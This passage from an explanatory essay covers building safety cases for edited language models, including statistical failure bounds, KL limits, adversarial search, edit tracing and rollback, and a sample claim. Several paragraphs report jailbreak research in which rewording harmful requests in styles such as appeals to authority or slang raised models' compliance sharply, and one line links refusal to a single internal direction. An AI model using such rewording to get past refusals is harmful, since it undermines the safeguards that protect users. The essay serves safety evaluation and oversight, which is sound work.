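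If p is one in a million, the first term is almost zero, so the limit becomes approximately −log(1 − q) ≤ 0.05, which allows q to be as high as 4.9%. The harmful reply could become about 49,000 times as common without breaking the limit. Guaranteeing that it stays below one in 100,000 would require a KL of no more than about 0.0000067.

Computing the KL in the opposite direction, on replies sampled from the edited model, gives a tighter limit. A KL of 0.05 would then allow the harmful reply's probability to reach 0.64%, which is still 6,400 times the original rate.

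It is better to test rare behaviours directly, with prompts likely to produce them. Testing 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and finding no new failures would give a limit of 0.1% for those requests. If such requests make up one in 10,000 of all prompts, the limit is one new failure of this kind per ten million prompts overall.

The original model will probably fail on some harmful requests too, so the editor should count changes in both directions. Suppose 12 replies become unsafe after the edit and 3 become safe. If the edit had no net effect, a changed reply would be equally likely to have become unsafe or safe, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time. This calculation, the exact McNemar test, detects only net changes. It would not detect an edit that made 50 replies unsafe and 50 safe, so the safety case should report both counts.

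### Shifted and adversarial inputs

A statistical limit applies to the distribution of prompts the editor sampled. That distribution is hard to specify for frontier models because, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes, the relevant setting will often be widespread use for open-ended purposes.

Small differences between the test prompts and those in real use can add more to the limit on the failure rate than its original 0.1%. If δ is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, the failure rate in real use is at most 0.1% + δ. For example, if prompts of a completely new kind replace 2% of the old ones, the limit rises to 2.1%. An editor who can show that no kind of prompt is more than five times as common in real use as in the test can claim a lower limit of 0.5%.

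The claim should also specify which model settings it covers. When Latif and colleagues turned on reasoning mode in Qwen3-1.7B without changing the weights, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. A test with reasoning off therefore provides little evidence about the same edited model with reasoning on.

If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, someone who tries 1,000 independent prompts has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and people who want the model to misbehave can find failures far more effectively by deliberately rewording their requests. Latif and colleagues tested 17 model configurations with 20 ways of rewriting harmful requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% when they were rewritten in the most effective style. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 23.2% and 58.5%. Neither model had been edited, so a safety case for an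 edit has to compare the model's behavior on such prompts before and after the edit.

A small edit could affect refusals in particular, because work that Latif and colleagues cite links refusal to a low-dimensional direction in a model's internal representations.

### A weight bound and its limits

Weight bounds might seem to fill these gaps because they cover untested inputs. Latif and colleagues derive such a bound for a method that makes reasoning models safer. The method changes weights throughout the model and is not designed to be low-rank, but its bound raises the same issues as a bound for an edit.

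At each step, the method moves the weights in a direction that improved a safety score and pulls them part of the way back towards their starting values. If uₜ is the total change so far, then

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − αλ)uₜ + αgₜ

where gₜ is the update direction, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. Suppose that no gₜ is longer than Γ and that αλ is between 0 and 1. The total change can then never exceed Γ/λ, because at that distance the pull back is as large as the largest possible step away. If the share of unsafe replies has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the weights, it can change by at most LΓ/λ.

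Latif and colleagues explain why this does not guarantee safety. They never estimated L or Γ, and they warn that L can be large. When a model always picks its top token, the unsafe rate can jump as soon as two logits cross, so a finite L may not exist. They also could not check how far the weights had moved, because the released files did not include the trained weights. Without a further constant, the bound also does not guarantee that the refusal direction survives.

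The bound is also two-sided, so it limits improvement as much as deterioration. On the 200 test prompts, the method reduced the share of unsafe replies from 15.4% to 9.9%. Any valid bound for that test must therefore allow a change of at least 5.5 percentage points in either direction, so the evidence that safety improved comes from the test rather than the bound.

KL measurements have a similar limit. A KL measured with a safety instruction in the system prompt does not bound the change in behaviour without that instruction. An editor who expects users to change the system prompt has to measure the KL for each version of the prompt.

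### Limits that trigger action

When edits continue after release, the safety case has to cover models that do not exist yet. It can do this by stating what the operator will do as changes accumulate. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term "dynamic safety case", which means a case that stays under review throughout a system's life. The paper also describes UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems that requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that flag possible violations of a claim.

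The measurements in an edited model's test schedule can serve as indicators, but they should not all trigger the same response. A large norm is a good reason to retest the model, but a small norm does not show that it is safe. Confirmed failures above the agreed limit are a reason to roll back the edit.

As acceptance limits when choosing settings for their edit, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues required perplexity to stay below 1.15 times its original value and any drop in the honest-answer rate on control questions to be less than five percentage points. In a sequence of edits, such limits have to compare each edited model with the original model, as the test schedule does.

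The rule also depends on how quickly monitoring can detect a problem. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random replies a day. If an edit causes new failures in 0.5% of replies, they will almost certainly see one on the first day. If the rate is one reply in 10,000, reviewers need 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing one. An assistant that gives a million replies a day would have produced about 3,000 failures by then.

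Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that regulators revoke approval immediately if new evidence invalidates it. For an edited model, this requires someone with the authority to restore the old version without waiting for the team that made the edit.

### Searching for unexpected side effects

Fixed tests cover only the problems that somebody expected. An automated search can look for others by generating many prompts, running the original and edited models on them, and keeping the prompts whose replies differ most. It can then vary those prompts and repeat the process.

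The rewording test by Latif and colleagues is a simple example. They applied the same 20 styles to a model before and after their safety training. The highest compliance rate with harmful requests in any style fell from 58.8% to 23.4%, and the most effective style changed from appeals to authority to slang. An editor who retested only the style that worked best on the old model would have missed the new weak point. (Latif and colleagues flag an unresolved inconsistency in the figures for the retrained model, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.)

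A single serious failure found by a search can be enough to defeat a safety claim. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the search's prompts are not a random sample of real use, so the formula for 3,000 independent prompts does not apply. To estimate how much the search would miss, the editor can run it on models with known side effects. If it finds 18 out of 20 side effects, there is some reason to trust it with similar problems, but it could still miss very different ones.

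A separate team with an incentive to find failures should run the search. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases and have been rejected by authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence. A developer can still publish the results of an adversarial search in an ordinary safety case.

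### Tracing and reversing edits

A safety case for an edited model also has to establish which edits it contains. An assessor who has the original weights can find every change by subtracting them from the current weights. Without the original weights, the assessor has to look for traces of the edits.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained part of a model to identify the inserted answer from an edited weight matrix, without the editing prompt. After training on 600 edited matrices, each version identified the answer in 88% to almost 100% of new cases for ROME and a variant of it, depending on the model. Accuracy was at least 85% on types of fact that were not in the training set. Each matrix tested had a single known edit, so the results do not show that the method could find every edit in a model with a long and unknown history.

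To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues removed the largest singular components of the edited matrix. They tried removing up to 15 components after ROME edits, with these best results on 310 edits:

| Model | Components removed | Original answer returned | Inserted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
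| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method works best when the edit dominates the matrix. In GPT2-XL, the largest singular component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit, compared with 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. In the running example, the largest component mostly belongs to the original matrix, so removing it would destroy the layer's main function and leave most of the edit in place. The percentages also measure only the next token after a prompt about the edited fact, not whether the rest of the model returned to normal.

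The operator should keep a copy of the original weights, because subtracting a saved ΔW may not restore them exactly due to rounding. A matching digital fingerprint confirms that the copy is unchanged. The operator should also practise the rollback before release, including reversing any changes to the system prompt or software that came with the edit. Restoring the weights cannot undo the consequences of replies that people have already acted on.

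### A model claim

The company with the new chief executive could make the following claim:

> On fewer than 0.2% of prompts, the edited model gives an unacceptable reply where the original model gives an acceptable one, at 95% confidence. The prompts are single questions in English like those customers asked in October 2026. Both models use the same system prompt, software and number format, and always choose the top-scoring token. The claim excludes deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

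The main evidence is the random sample of 3,000 prompts, all in English, with no new failures. The company also supplies the fingerprints of both sets of weights, the comparison on harmful requests, the record of the automated search and the result of a practice rollback. The claim depends on four assumptions:

- The prompts are independent and represent the stated use, and the company did not use them to choose the edit.
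- Reviewers catch at least half of all new failures. This is why the claim gives a limit of 0.2% when the sample alone would support 0.1%.
- The original model's safety case is still valid for this use.
- Any filters or monitoring models that protect customers still work on the edited model's replies.

The claim expires after three months, or earlier under any of these conditions:

- Anyone changes the weights again, including by compressing them to a lower precision. The company must then test the new version on a fresh sample.
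- The system prompt, software or decoding method changes, or the assistant gains a new tool or group of users. The old evidence no longer covers the setting, so the company must retest.
- More than 1% of recent prompts are of a kind that was absent from the sample. The company must draw a new sample that includes them.
- Monitoring or an outside report reveals a new failure that could seriously harm someone, or new failures exceed 0.2% in a random sample of at least 3,000 recent prompts. The company must restore the original weights first and investigate afterwards.
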